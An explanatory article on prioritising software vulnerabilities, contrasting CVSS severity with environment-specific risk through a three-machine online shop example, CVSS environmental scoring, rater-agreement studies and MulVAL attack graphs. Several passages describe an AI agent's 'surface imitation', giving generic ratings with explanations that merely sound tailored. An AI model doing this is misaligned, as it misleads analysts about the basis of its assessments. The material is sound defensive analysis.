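# Can AI agents judge security risk in a particular environment, or only generic severity?

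## How severity differs from risk

Vulnerability management is the work of finding known flaws in an organisation's software, deciding which to fix first, and getting them fixed. Deciding is the hard part, and companies have begun to hand some of it to AI agents, which are language models that take several steps and use tools, such as database queries, to finish a task. Anyone can look up a flaw's general severity, but the risk it poses to a particular company depends on where the flawed software runs, who can reach it, and what other systems can be reached through it. An AI agent may be able to work out that risk, or it may only repeat the general rating in wording that sounds specific to the company, and it is hard to tell which from a single answer.

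### From flaw to score

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has kept a public catalogue of vulnerabilities since 1999. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means to read data, alter data or stop a system from working. A bug with no effect on security should not count. Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it to the program or to an organisation authorised to issue identifiers, often the product's maker. The flaw then gets its own number, and people in the field call the flaw itself "a CVE".

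Most CVEs also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 are high and scores from 9.0 are critical. The organisation that issued the identifier may supply the score. If it doesn't, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database may calculate one. These analysts use only public material, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process* from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database. They concentrate on flaws that attackers have already exploited, software in federal use and certain critical software. Neither the organisation nor the analysts need to have seen the network of the company that reads the score.

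The CVSS base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", according to a section heading in the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has much the same heading. The base score is the one published for everyone, before any adjustment for a user's environment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as system-agnostic and worst-case, and contrasts it with scores for a specific deployment, which CVSS users can produce by filling in optional fields.

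Severity, or theoretical risk, is how bad a flaw is regardless of who runs the software, assuming circumstances that favour the attacker. Practical risk, or environment-specific risk, is how likely someone is to exploit the flaw on a particular organisation's systems and how much damage that would do. A flaw with a severity score of 9.8 keeps that score on a machine that no attacker can reach, even though the practical risk there is low.

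### Why organisations have to rank

Security teams count each flaw on each machine as a separate finding, so a single CVE in common software can produce hundreds of findings. Each repair may need testing, a restart and approval for downtime. A company with thousands of open findings therefore has to work through them in some order, and that order determines how long its most dangerous flaws stay open.

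VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, had counted more than 100,000 new CVEs by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the company believes researchers used AI to find most of them. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset drawn from the CVE Program's records, the monthly figures rise from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Besides AI, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organisations clearing their backlogs and to open-source projects only now getting sustained scrutiny.

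Base scores do little to narrow down which vulnerabilities to fix first. Half of the CVEs that Epoch AI recorded for 2026 up to 5 December are rated high or critical, and about 11,500 are critical. No single organisation runs all the affected products, but if the vulnerabilities in its own systems follow similar proportions, sorting by score will still place half of them in the top two categories.

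Attackers use few of these flaws. In 2025 they exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new ones, about 1%, according to VulnCheck figures in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. Some of the 495 date from earlier years, so the 1.4% is a ratio of two counts and not the share of new CVEs that were exploited. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a percentage, mainly because more organisations may now issue CVE identifiers, which increases the number of CVEs without increasing the number that attackers use.

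Counting only the CVEs published in that half-year gives a cleaner figure. Garrity found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 of them within 31 days of publication. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs in Epoch AI's data for the same months, and the share will rise as later evidence comes in.

The number of exploited flaws is growing too, but more slowly than the number of published ones. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Cisco's threat intelligence unit showing that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to KEV, the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, rose 37%. Microsoft's October release carried 1,415 advisories, 85 of them critical, and attackers had exploited one.

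According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity by 22 May. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI to rate the bugs that are found. Exploitation data can help with that rating, but only to a limited extent, because a flaw that attackers are exploiting elsewhere endangers a company only if it runs the affected software where they can reach it.

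### One flaw on three machines

Suppose an online shop runs software with a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely without logging in, and the flaw has a base score of 9.8. The software is on three machines. One is the public payment server. Another is a build server on the internal network, which turns the programmers' code into finished software and holds the key for deploying it to the payment server. The third is a laboratory machine that isn't connected to any network. A scanner that uses only the base score will list three findings at 9.8.

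Judging a machine's risk requires three facts beyond severity: its asset value, its exposure, and the attack paths involving it. Asset value is how much the organisation would lose if an attacker compromised the system or its data. Exposure is who can reach the vulnerable component, and through which controls, such as a firewall or a login gateway. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification describes two similar factors as particular to a user's environment: the relative importance of the vulnerable system and the security controls around it. An attack path is a sequence of steps an attacker could take from a starting point to a valuable system.

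| Machine | Asset value | Exposure | Attack path | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server | High: card data and sales | Anyone on the internet | Direct | First |
| Build server | Low in itself | Anyone already on the internal network | Through the deployment key to the payment server | Close second |
| Laboratory machine | Low: test data | Someone in the room | Leads nowhere | Routine maintenance |

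The risk to the payment server is easy to judge because every fact about the server supports the same conclusion. The laboratory machine is nearly as easy to judge, provided it is isolated and has no leftover maintenance connection.

The build server's risk is harder to judge because it depends on what an attacker could reach from there. Much like the laboratory machine, the build server is out of outsiders' reach and holds no customer data, and the shop could replace it in a day or two. But an attacker who has broken into an employee's laptop, perhaps with a fraudulent email, can reach the build server and use the flaw to take control of it without a password. The build server holds the deployment key, and the payment server accepts any code that arrives with that key. The attacker can therefore take control of the payment server, the most valuable machine in the company.

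Fixing the payment server first would not block this attack, because the last step uses a key that works as its owners intended. Even a fully repaired payment server would accept the attacker's code. Somebody also has to fix the build server or move the key.

The easier it is for an attacker to get a foothold inside the network, the closer the build server comes to first place. The gap is small if every laptop in the company can reach the server, and wider if only two administrators can, through a well-guarded gateway. Competent analysts could disagree about the server's exact rank, but they would hardly dispute that it belongs above the laboratory machine.

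Attackers seem to value systems for the access they give. Garrity found that developer tools and device-management platforms were among the categories that attackers exploited fastest in the first half of 2026, and thought this was likely because companies deploy them widely and they give a lot of access. Google's analysts tracked 90 flaws that were exploited in 2025 before a fix existed, and 43 of them were in enterprise technologies. TechInformed reports that the analysts gave a similar explanation, that attackers value infrastructure with privileged access.

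Access is also a criterion in the US definition of critical software, which NIST uses to decide which CVEs its analysts should work on. The definition covers software with direct or privileged access to computing resources, which would include many build servers. But it applies to a kind of software wherever it runs, so it would cover the shop's build server even if the programmers had moved the deployment key elsewhere. Only someone who knows the shop's network or can query it can tell where the key is.

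### Contextual judgment and surface imitation

The three machines can be used to test whether an agent has contextual judgment, meaning that its ratings change correctly when relevant facts about the environment change and stay the same when only irrelevant facts change. If the deployment key is removed from the build server and nothing else changes, the server's rating should drop sharply. Renaming the server to include the word "critical" should not affect its rating. Connecting the laboratory machine to the office network should raise that machine's rating by an amount that depends on what it can then reach.

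Surface imitation is when an agent mentions exposure, asset value and attack paths but bases its rating on generic severity. Such an agent would rate all three machines critical and write a different, well-informed paragraph for each. If the key were removed, the agent might change its paragraph about the build server but not the rating.

An agent could also fail in a way that fits neither description. It might have learned a crude rule, such as lowering the rating of anything internal by a level or two. Its ratings would respond to the environment, and it would get the payment server and the laboratory machine right. But it would get the build server wrong, because the key matters more there than the internal location. This agent would get full marks on a test made up only of public servers and isolated machines.

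An agent's explanation alone does not show whether it judged risk in a particular environment or only generic severity. Take the sentence "This server faces the internet and handles card payments, so the flaw needs urgent attention." It is true of the payment server, but it would be equally true if the agent had looked up the flaw's 9.8 severity score, settled on "urgent" and then added a reason. The description of the machine supplied the facts, and language models have read a great deal of security writing, which routinely links such facts with urgency. The payment server is also a poor test case because generic severity and practical risk lead to the same answer there.

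An explanation of the build server's rating that names the deployment key is better evidence, but still not enough. It shows that the agent noticed the key, but the key may not have affected the rating. Testing that requires removing the key and asking for the rating again. An agent could also explain its ratings badly, or not at all, and still change them when it should. Explanations are still useful to the analyst who receives them. If an agent says that a key on one machine opens another, the analyst can check whether it does. But checking that claim about the network doesn't show how the agent arrived at its rating.

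Language models can produce a rating without assessing anything. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google's analysts had concluded with high confidence that criminals used AI to develop a piece of attack code, and that one sign was a hallucinated severity score in the code. The model had apparently put a score where scores had appeared in its training data. This is one case, and it concerns severity rather than risk in a particular network, so it doesn't show how often agents make up ratings when a company asks them to rank its findings.

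A wrong rating does not prove surface imitation either. If nobody told the agent about the deployment key and it could not look it up, it will probably rank the build server too low, however well it reasons. Any test of judgment therefore has to record what the agent knew and what it could have found out.

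## How CVSS adjusts a severity score for the environment

CVSS includes a method for adjusting a base score for a particular machine. An organisation answers extra questions about the machine, and a formula recalculates the score from the answers. The method gives different scores to the online shop's payment server and its laboratory machine. It works less well for the build server, whose risk comes from a key that gives access to another machine.

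### The metric groups

A CVSS score is calculated from multiple-choice answers called metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* sorts them into base, temporal and environmental groups.

The base group has eight metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be (attack vector), whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker can't control (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether another person has to take part (user interaction). Three more rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads to components under a different access control system. The shop's flaw gets the worst rating on every metric except scope, which is "unchanged", so its base score is 9.8.

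People who assign base metrics must assume that the attacker knows the target well and that the software is configured so that the attack is possible. They must ignore a particular target's firewall rules and other defences, which FIRST reserves for the environmental metric group.

The temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether attack code exists and whether the maker has released a fix. Each multiplies the score by at most 1, so they can only lower it, and not by much. If nobody has written attack code for the shop's flaw, the multiplier is 0.91 and the score falls from 9.8 to 9.0, which is still critical.

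The environmental group has two kinds of field. The security requirements, which roughly correspond to asset value, record how badly the organisation would suffer if this machine lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The modified base metrics, which account for exposure, let an analyst replace any base answer with the locally correct one. For example, if attackers can reach the software only from the machine's own keyboard, the analyst can change the attack vector from "network" to "local".

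### Working out the score for two machines

With scope unchanged and the temporal fields empty, the version 3.1 environmental formula is:

- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − CR × C) × (1 − IR × I) × (1 − AR × A), or 0.915 if that is smaller
- Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

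C, I and A are the damage ratings, and each is 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. CR, IR and AR are the matching security requirements, and each is 1.5 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. The attack vector is 0.85 for network and 0.55 for local. The other three exploitability values for the shop's flaw are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85.

An attacker has to sit at the laboratory machine's keyboard, so the attack vector is local. Losing the data would barely affect the shop, so all three requirements are low. Each bracket in the first line becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.72. Multiplying the three brackets gives 0.373, so the sub-score is 0.627 and the impact is 4.02. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.52. The sum is 6.54, which rounds up to 6.6. Local access alone would have lowered the score to 8.4, and the low requirements account for the further drop to 6.6.

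A score of 6.6 is still rather high for a machine that gives no access to other systems and that only someone in the room can attack. The formula adds impact and exploitability, so a flaw that is almost impossible to reach still gets all its points for impact. If the formula multiplied them, as people often do with likelihood and harm when they estimate risk, that flaw would score close to zero. Even if the attacker had to take the machine apart, which CVSS calls physical access, the score would only fall to 5.0.

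For the payment server, the base answers don't change, and the confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements are all high. Each bracket becomes 1 − 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.16, which would give a sub-score of 0.996, but the formula caps it at 0.915, so the impact is 5.87. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 and rounding up gives 9.8, the same as the base score, whereas without the cap the score would have been 10.0.

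The cap is just above 0.9148, the sub-score that three high damage ratings produce when all the requirements are medium. Declaring a machine vital to the business therefore doesn't change the score of a flaw that does maximal damage. It can raise the score of a milder flaw. For example, a flaw that is just as easy to exploit but does only low damage has a base score of 7.3, which rises to 8.4 on the payment server. An analyst can raise the more damaging flaw's score by changing the scope, but only from 9.8 to the maximum of 10.0. So the environmental fields affect the worst flaws almost entirely by lowering their scores, and the payment server stands out only if someone has lowered the scores for the other machines.

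### The build server

The build server is on the internal network and has little value in itself, so its three requirements are low. Its attack vector could be "network" or "adjacent". Under the version 3.1 specification, analysts should choose "network" even when the attacker has to be inside the company's own network, which gives a score of 8.0. But in an implementation guide from January 2026, FIRST lets analysts change "network" to "adjacent" for a machine behind a firewall, which lowers the score to 6.9. The guide is for version 4.0, though its concepts are meant to apply to 3.1 as well.

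| Machine | Attack vector | Security requirements | Environmental score (v3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server | Network | High | 9.8 |
| Build server, internal network counted as "network" | Network | Low | 8.0 |
| Build server, internal network counted as "adjacent" | Adjacent | Low | 6.9 |
| Laboratory machine | Local | Low | 6.6 |

The build server scores 6.9, which is 0.3 points above the laboratory machine, and both are in the medium band. That gap means very little, because FIRST accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended band when it fitted the formula to its experts' severity ratings. An organization that followed these scores might well leave both machines for routine maintenance, although the build server should be a close second in priority to the payment server.

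An analyst who already knows about the deployment key can produce a more accurate score. They can change the scope, on the grounds that the damage reaches the payment server, and enter the payment server's high security requirements instead of the build server's low ones. With an adjacent attack vector, the score is then 9.7, which is about right. Other analysts might object, because FIRST wants the damage ratings to cover the outcome most directly tied to the attack, and here the attacker has to steal a key and then use it.

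The bigger problem is that the analyst has to find the path before filling in the fields. CVSS has no field for recording that the build server holds a key or that the payment server accepts it. If the programmers move the key, the score stays at 9.7 until somebody notices and rescores the machine.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the temporal group with a threat group. The threat group's only metric, exploit maturity, covers whether anyone has reported attacks and whether attack code is public. This information now affects the score much more than before. In one of the implementation guide's examples, local defences lower a score to 5.4, and it drops to 2.0 once the analyst adds that there are no reported exploits.

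FIRST also dropped scope. Raters now judge damage to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent systems" separately, and analysts can override both sets of ratings for their own environment. This suits the build server better because an analyst can rate the server itself as unimportant and still enter high damage to other systems. The low security requirements won't reduce the ratings for other systems. But a single set of ratings covers everything beyond the machine. It doesn't identify the payment server or the key, and the analyst still has to know about the path in advance.

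This version also replaces the formula with a lookup table. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the severity of examples from each set, and built the table from their comparisons. Small adjustments then separate the scores of combinations within a set. The shop's flaw has a base score of 9.3 in this version if it does no direct damage to other systems.

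Smaller changes include a new base metric for conditions that must hold on the target before an attack can work, a new environmental value for injury to people, and a supplemental group that adds information without affecting the score. Scores also carry labels showing which metrics were used. "CVSS-B" means base metrics only, and "CVSS-BTE" means base, threat and environmental metrics.

One of the guide's examples concerns a critical flaw in Jenkins, a program that companies commonly use to build software. FIRST points out that build servers may run only while a build is in progress, and that attackers can probably reach them only from protected networks, so an analyst could record that the attack depends on timing. This is reasonable, and both points may be true of the shop's server, but the example leaves out what the server can reach. The guide's list of asset attributes that can change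 a score includes firewalls, encryption and load balancing, but has no entry for the subsequent-system fields.

### Why the fields usually stay empty

Few organisations seem to use the environmental metrics. Rapid7 (2023), a company that sells vulnerability management software, wrote before version 4.0 came out that only the base group had been used in practice. FIRST's guide says that adding environmental metrics on their own is rare. Neither source gives a count, but FIRST has no obvious reason to understate the use of its own standard.

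The environmental fields are hard to fill in mainly because nobody outside the organisation can supply the values. They require an inventory of the organisation's machines, including where each one sits in the network, which controls protect it and how important its data is. Threat information is easier to get because an organisation can download it, often for free. FIRST concedes that a typical inventory is far from complete, and it advises analysts to confirm that a control works before lowering a score because of it.

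Environmental scoring is also a lot of work. Version 3.1 has 11 environmental fields and version 4.0 has 14, and the right values can differ for each flaw on each machine. In a survey described below, CVSS users said one assessment takes about five minutes on average. At that rate, 5,000 findings would take one person more than 400 hours.

Automation can reduce the work. FIRST suggests updating scores in bulk when a whole section of the network is behind a firewall. In its guide, contributors report large efficiency gains from their own use of environmental scoring, but they give no figures. For the shop, a bulk update would lower the scores for every internal system, including the build server. An inventory system that works correctly would thus apply the same crude rule that an AI agent might learn.

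CVSS assigns default values to fields left empty. In version 3.1, empty requirements count as medium and empty modified metrics keep their base values, so the environmental score equals the base score. In version 4.0, empty requirements count as high, and an empty exploit maturity field counts as if attacks had been reported. FIRST chose these worst-case defaults on purpose, although according to its guide only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits. With the fields left empty, the shop's three machines all score 9.8 in version 3.1 and 9.3 in version 4.0.

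These defaults also affect which machines an organisation should label first. Labelling the most important machines, a natural first step, would not change the score for the shop's flaw in either version, because "high" runs into the cap in one and matches the default in the other. The shop would have to label its unimportant machines instead, and those are probably the ones it has the worst records of.

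### How far people agree when they score

Even with complete records, people often disagree about which answer fits. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS in their work. Each rated four of eight vulnerabilities under version 3.1. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, which experienced raters had said often cause arguments. They took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published examples.

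For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% correctly chose "network" as the attack vector, and about 30% chose "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, where "local" was correct, the split was roughly 60 to 40. The researchers classed the agreement in both cases as poor. On the shop's flaw, the same disagreement would mean a score of either 9.8 or 8.4.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Each person rated several vulnerabilities, so the share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower.

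Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes seemed to have more to do with unclear metrics than with the raters' years of work or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read. The raters were volunteers, many of them recruited through mailing lists, Reddit and news articles. The researchers picked metrics they expected to cause trouble, so agreement across all eight metrics may be better than these results suggest.

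*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. After an introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short written descriptions, using CVSS version 3, which none of them had used before. The benchmark was the scores that the group of experts behind CVSS had given the same vulnerabilities.

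Security knowledge lowered the odds of an error by roughly 30% to 60%, depending on the metric. Professional experience added little to that. The professionals were clearly better than the security students on only one metric, user interaction, which they got wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for both groups of students. User interaction has only two possible answers in version 3, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

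Most errors were a single step, such as "low" instead of "high", and the final severity scores were only slightly off on average. This is more reassuring than the error rates for single metrics. But CVSS maps a very large number of metric combinations to 101 possible scores, so a human rater or an AI system could get several metrics wrong and still reach the right score.

Scope is particularly hard to rate. Allodi and colleagues, as quoted by Wunder and colleagues, left it out of their comparison because even the experts who designed CVSS disagreed about it. In a preliminary survey for Wunder and colleagues' study, 8 of 18 experienced raters called scope difficult. Scope is also the field an analyst would have to change to give the build server its 9.7. Both experiments came before version 4.0, which split scope into separate damage ratings, so they can't show whether that change has improved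 agreement.

Published scores can also depend on who assigns them, because a product's maker knows how the software behaves in its usual configuration, while analysts at the National Vulnerability Database have only public material. In an older experiment by Holm and Afridi, 384 people each scored ten vulnerabilities under CVSS version 2. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the ratings fell into a different severity category from the database's. These were individual raters, so the figure doesn't measure how often makers and the database disagree.

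### Expert scores as ground truth

Testing an AI system requires ground truth, meaning answers to compare its ratings with, and a single expert's scores are a weak choice. If the raters in the Acrobat example are typical, one expert picked at random would give the wrong attack vector 40% of the time. A majority vote among three would still be wrong about 35% of the time, assuming they judged independently. A system that disagreed with such an answer key might be right, so to interpret its error rate, a tester would want to know how often a second expert, or the same expert some months later, disagrees with the key.

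All of these studies measured general severity. The participants read a description of a flaw and knew nothing about any company's network, so the studies don't show how well experts agree on environment-specific risk. Experts might agree more if they knew the facts about the network. In comments to Wunder and colleagues, participants said 67 times that they had too little context to judge the damage ratings. They said this only eight times about attack vector, yet they still disagreed about it, so better records would settle some disagreements but not others.

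Scores from the National Vulnerability Database are unsuitable as ground truth for environment-specific risk, because a system that rated the shop's flaw 9.8 on all three machines would match the database every time. Researchers have used these scores to test language models that predict CVSS scores from descriptions, and they are convenient for this because there are so many of them.

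## How MulVAL traces attack paths through a network

An attack graph models all the attack paths that follow from a network's layout and vulnerabilities. It can reveal paths like the one from the shop's build server to the payment server, which CVSS users have to find for themselves. MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005, builds an attack graph from a list of facts about the network.

### The first attack graphs

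In the 1990s, vulnerability scanners checked machines one at a time and gave administrators a list of things to fix. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed linking the items on such lists into longer attacks. Their system builds a graph from templates for known kinds of attack, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and resources. Each node is a stage of an attack, such as control of a particular machine with particular privileges. Each edge is an action that moves the attacker to the next stage, and it can be assigned a probability of success.

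If the actions succeed or fail independently, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its edges. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, like those in route planners, can find the most likely attack path.

Sheyner and colleagues automated the construction in 2002 with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state, such as an intruder having administrator rights on the database server. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one way into that state, but theirs returned all of them. The paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), also explains how to find, without using probabilities, a minimal set of attack steps that defenders must block to stop the intruder.

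### Facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a network as a list of facts. A scanner on each machine reports which programs the machine runs, with which privileges, and which have known flaws. A vulnerability database supplies each flaw's effect and whether an attacker must already be on the machine to exploit it. A firewall management tool can supply the permitted connections between machines. Administrators enter by hand who has which accounts, where the important data is, and who may use it.

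MulVAL then applies rules, each with some conditions and a conclusion. The 2005 version has 24. In plain words, two of the most important are:

- If an attacker can reach a program over the network, and the program has a flaw that gives remote attackers control, the attacker can run code on that machine with the program's privileges.
- If an attacker controls one machine, and the network lets it connect to another, the attacker can reach the other machine.

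A conclusion from one rule can satisfy a condition of another, so MulVAL keeps applying the rules until they produce no new conclusions. Because the rules describe general kinds of attack, a new CVE usually requires a new fact but no new rule.

For the online shop, the attacker starts on the internet. The payment server accepts connections from the internet and has the flaw, so MulVAL immediately concludes that the attacker can control it. Reaching the build server takes more steps. Someone has to specify in MulVAL's input that a fraudulent email can give an attacker control of an employee's laptop. The laptop can connect to the build server, which also has the flaw, so MulVAL concludes that the attacker can control that server too.

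Neither of the two rules covers the deployment key, because a server that accepts code with a valid key is working normally. The shop would need an extra rule under which an attacker who controls a machine that holds a key also controls any machine that accepts code with that key. Ou and colleagues expected users to add rules for the normal behaviour of a few programs, and had already written one for shared files. In one of their examples, workstations run programs from a file server, so an attacker who takes over the file server can also take over the workstations, even if the workstations have no flaws of their own.

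The laboratory machine also has the flaw, but nothing connects to it. The network access condition therefore fails, so the machine doesn't appear on any attack path.

MulVAL's conclusions change when the relevant facts change. If the programmers move the key and someone updates the list, the path through the build server disappears. Renaming the build server has no effect. In this narrow sense, MulVAL has contextual judgment by design, as long as its facts and rules are right. But it only determines whether a conclusion can be derived, so on its own it can't distinguish an easy path from a difficult one.

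Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four known flaws on the workstations. Only one, in an image-handling library, let an outsider reach the users' files. The other three were in the operating system's kernel, and an attacker could exploit them only from an account on the machine. After the administrators repaired the library, MulVAL found no remaining violation of their security policy, so they could leave the kernel flaws unpatched and avoid a restart.

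This saving, which base scores can't provide, depends on the assumption that all seven hundred users were trustworthy. If an attacker stole one user's password, the kernel flaws would matter. An analyst could check this by adding the stolen account as a fact and running the program again.

The 2005 version also leaves out flaws that only expose or alter data, because the vulnerability database didn't record which data. On the build server, a flaw that only let an attacker read files could reveal the deployment key. That version of MulVAL does cover flaws that give an attacker more privileges or stop a service, which were 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the collection the researchers used.

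### Why the graphs stay manageable

The earlier attack graphs grew very quickly because each node described the state of the whole network. If that state is a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the attacker controls the build server, ten facts allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. An attacker can't bring about every combination, but the graphs were still enormous. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five flaws each, and it took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million edges. Many paths in such graphs differ only in the order of unrelated steps.

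Each node in a MulVAL graph is one fact or one use of a rule. The fact "The attacker controls the build server" appears once, whatever else the attacker controls. This works if gaining one privilege never makes the attacker lose another, an assumption called monotonicity. A conclusion then stays true once MulVAL has derived it, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. Real attacks can violate this assumption, for example by crashing a machine that the attacker needs later. Ou and colleagues argue that even these attacks have causes in the network's configuration, and that the rules can express those causes without the low-level details.

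The size of the graph depends mostly on the rule about connections, which applies to pairs of machines. N machines form about N² pairs, so the number of steps in the derivation grows at most in proportion to N². A thousand machines give about a million pairs, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of a thousand yes-or-no facts. The researchers generated graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. The running time grew somewhat faster than N² because looking up facts takes longer in a large table.

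The number of paths can still grow exponentially. An earlier version of MulVAL listed paths one by one and ran into this problem on a real network of 20 machines. The graph avoids listing every path by storing each shared step once. This is usually enough for ranking repairs, since defenders need to know which facts the paths depend on and rarely need the full list.

### The shop's attack graph with probabilities

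To rank the repairs, the shop needs to know how likely each path is to succeed. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for NIST, propagate attack likelihoods through an attack graph and use the result to choose between repairs. If the steps are independent, the calculation needs two operations:

- When a step has several conditions, multiply their probabilities together, and multiply by the step's own chance of success.
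- When an attacker can get the same result in several ways, multiply the chances that each way fails, and subtract the product from 1.

The table below lists the steps in the shop's graph. The probabilities are illustrative, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the attacker has already met its conditions.

| What the step needs | What the attacker gains | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
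| Internet access to the payment server, and the flaw | Control of the payment server | 0.8 |
| An employee who falls for a fraudulent email | Control of a laptop | 0.5 |
| Control of a laptop, its connection to the build server, and the flaw | Control of the build server | 0.8 |
| Control of the build server, and the deployment key | Control of the payment server | 0.9 |

The direct attack has a 0.8 probability of success. The path through the build server has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 probability of success. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the attacker's chance of controlling the payment server is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.36) = 0.872, or about 87%.

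| Repair | Chance of losing the payment server afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Fix the flaw on the laboratory machine | 87% |
| Fix the flaw on the build server, or move the key | 80% |
| Fix the flaw on the payment server | 36% |
| Fix the payment server, and fix the build server or move the key | 0% |

Fixing the payment server lowers the chance most, by about 51 percentage points. The shop should fix the build server next and the laboratory machine last. The environmental CVSS scores of those two machines were only 0.3 points apart, but in the graph, only fixing the build server helps protect the payment server.

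Fixing the build server first would lower the chance by only 7 points, compared with 51 for the payment server, because the direct route would still be open. Once the shop has fixed the payment server, fixing the build server lowers the chance from 36% to zero, though zero means only that the model contains no other path. A tool that ranked all the repairs once, by how much each would help on its own, would understate how urgent the build server becomes after the payment server is fixed, so the shop should recalculate after each repair.

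These figures cover likelihood but not harm. MulVAL can show that an attacker could reach a machine, but the shop has to decide how much harm losing that machine would cause. If the laboratory machine held the only copy of valuable research, it would need its own calculation, starting with who can enter the room.

### When steps are not independent

The calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful in the shop, because the payment server and the build server have the same flaw, so an attacker whose code works against one will probably succeed against the other.

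In the extreme case, the attacker has working code with probability 0.8, and that code works on every machine they can reach. Any time the path through the build server would succeed, the direct attack would too, so the total is 80%, not 87%. Fixing only the build server wouldn't lower it. But after the payment server is fixed, the remaining chance is still 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. The order of the repairs stays the same, and the case for recalculating gets stronger.

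Shared steps cause a similar error. Suppose the payment server is fixed, but a second internal server has the same flaw and a copy of the key. The attacker now has two paths, each with a probability of 0.36. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.64² = 59%. But both paths begin with control of a laptop, which has a probability of 0.5, so the true probability can't be above 50%.

The solution is to count the laptop once. After that step, each path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. Multiplying by 0.5 for the laptop step gives 46%. This is easy to do by hand for one shared step but difficult in a large network, where paths share many steps and can form loops. For example, control of a machine may let an attacker change its files, and changing its files may give control. A calculation that ignores the loop would count a step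 as one of its own causes.

### Missing facts and invented probabilities

MulVAL can't find a path that runs through a machine missing from its list. FIRST concedes that companies' inventories are often incomplete, and automatic scanning only partly solves the problem. When Ou and colleagues tested their scanner on an international research network, they selected 47 machines, could log into 39 and installed the scanner on 33. Within 15 minutes, 29 had reported. A cautious administrator could assume that every machine that doesn't report has a serious flaw, and see which paths that opens. This avoids false reassurance, but it would produce many false alarms if many machines didn't report.

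Connections also change. Phillips and Swiler expected keeping records by hand to be tedious and error-prone, and wanted machines to report their settings to a central server. Ou and colleagues recommend scanning each machine periodically and whenever its configuration changes, then repeating the analysis. This is feasible because their program took about 16 seconds for 2,000 machines. But a fast analysis helps only if someone or some tool records the change. If a programmer copies the deployment key to another machine, no firewall rule changes, so a tool that reads only firewall rules won't detect it.

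MulVAL offers a good but partial way to account for flaws that nobody has found yet. An administrator can add hypothetical flaws and see what attacks they would allow. For 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, testing every single flaw took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. These tests identify networks that a single newly discovered flaw would expose to attack. They don't show which flaws are likely to be discovered, so they are more useful for designing a network than for ranking this week's repairs.

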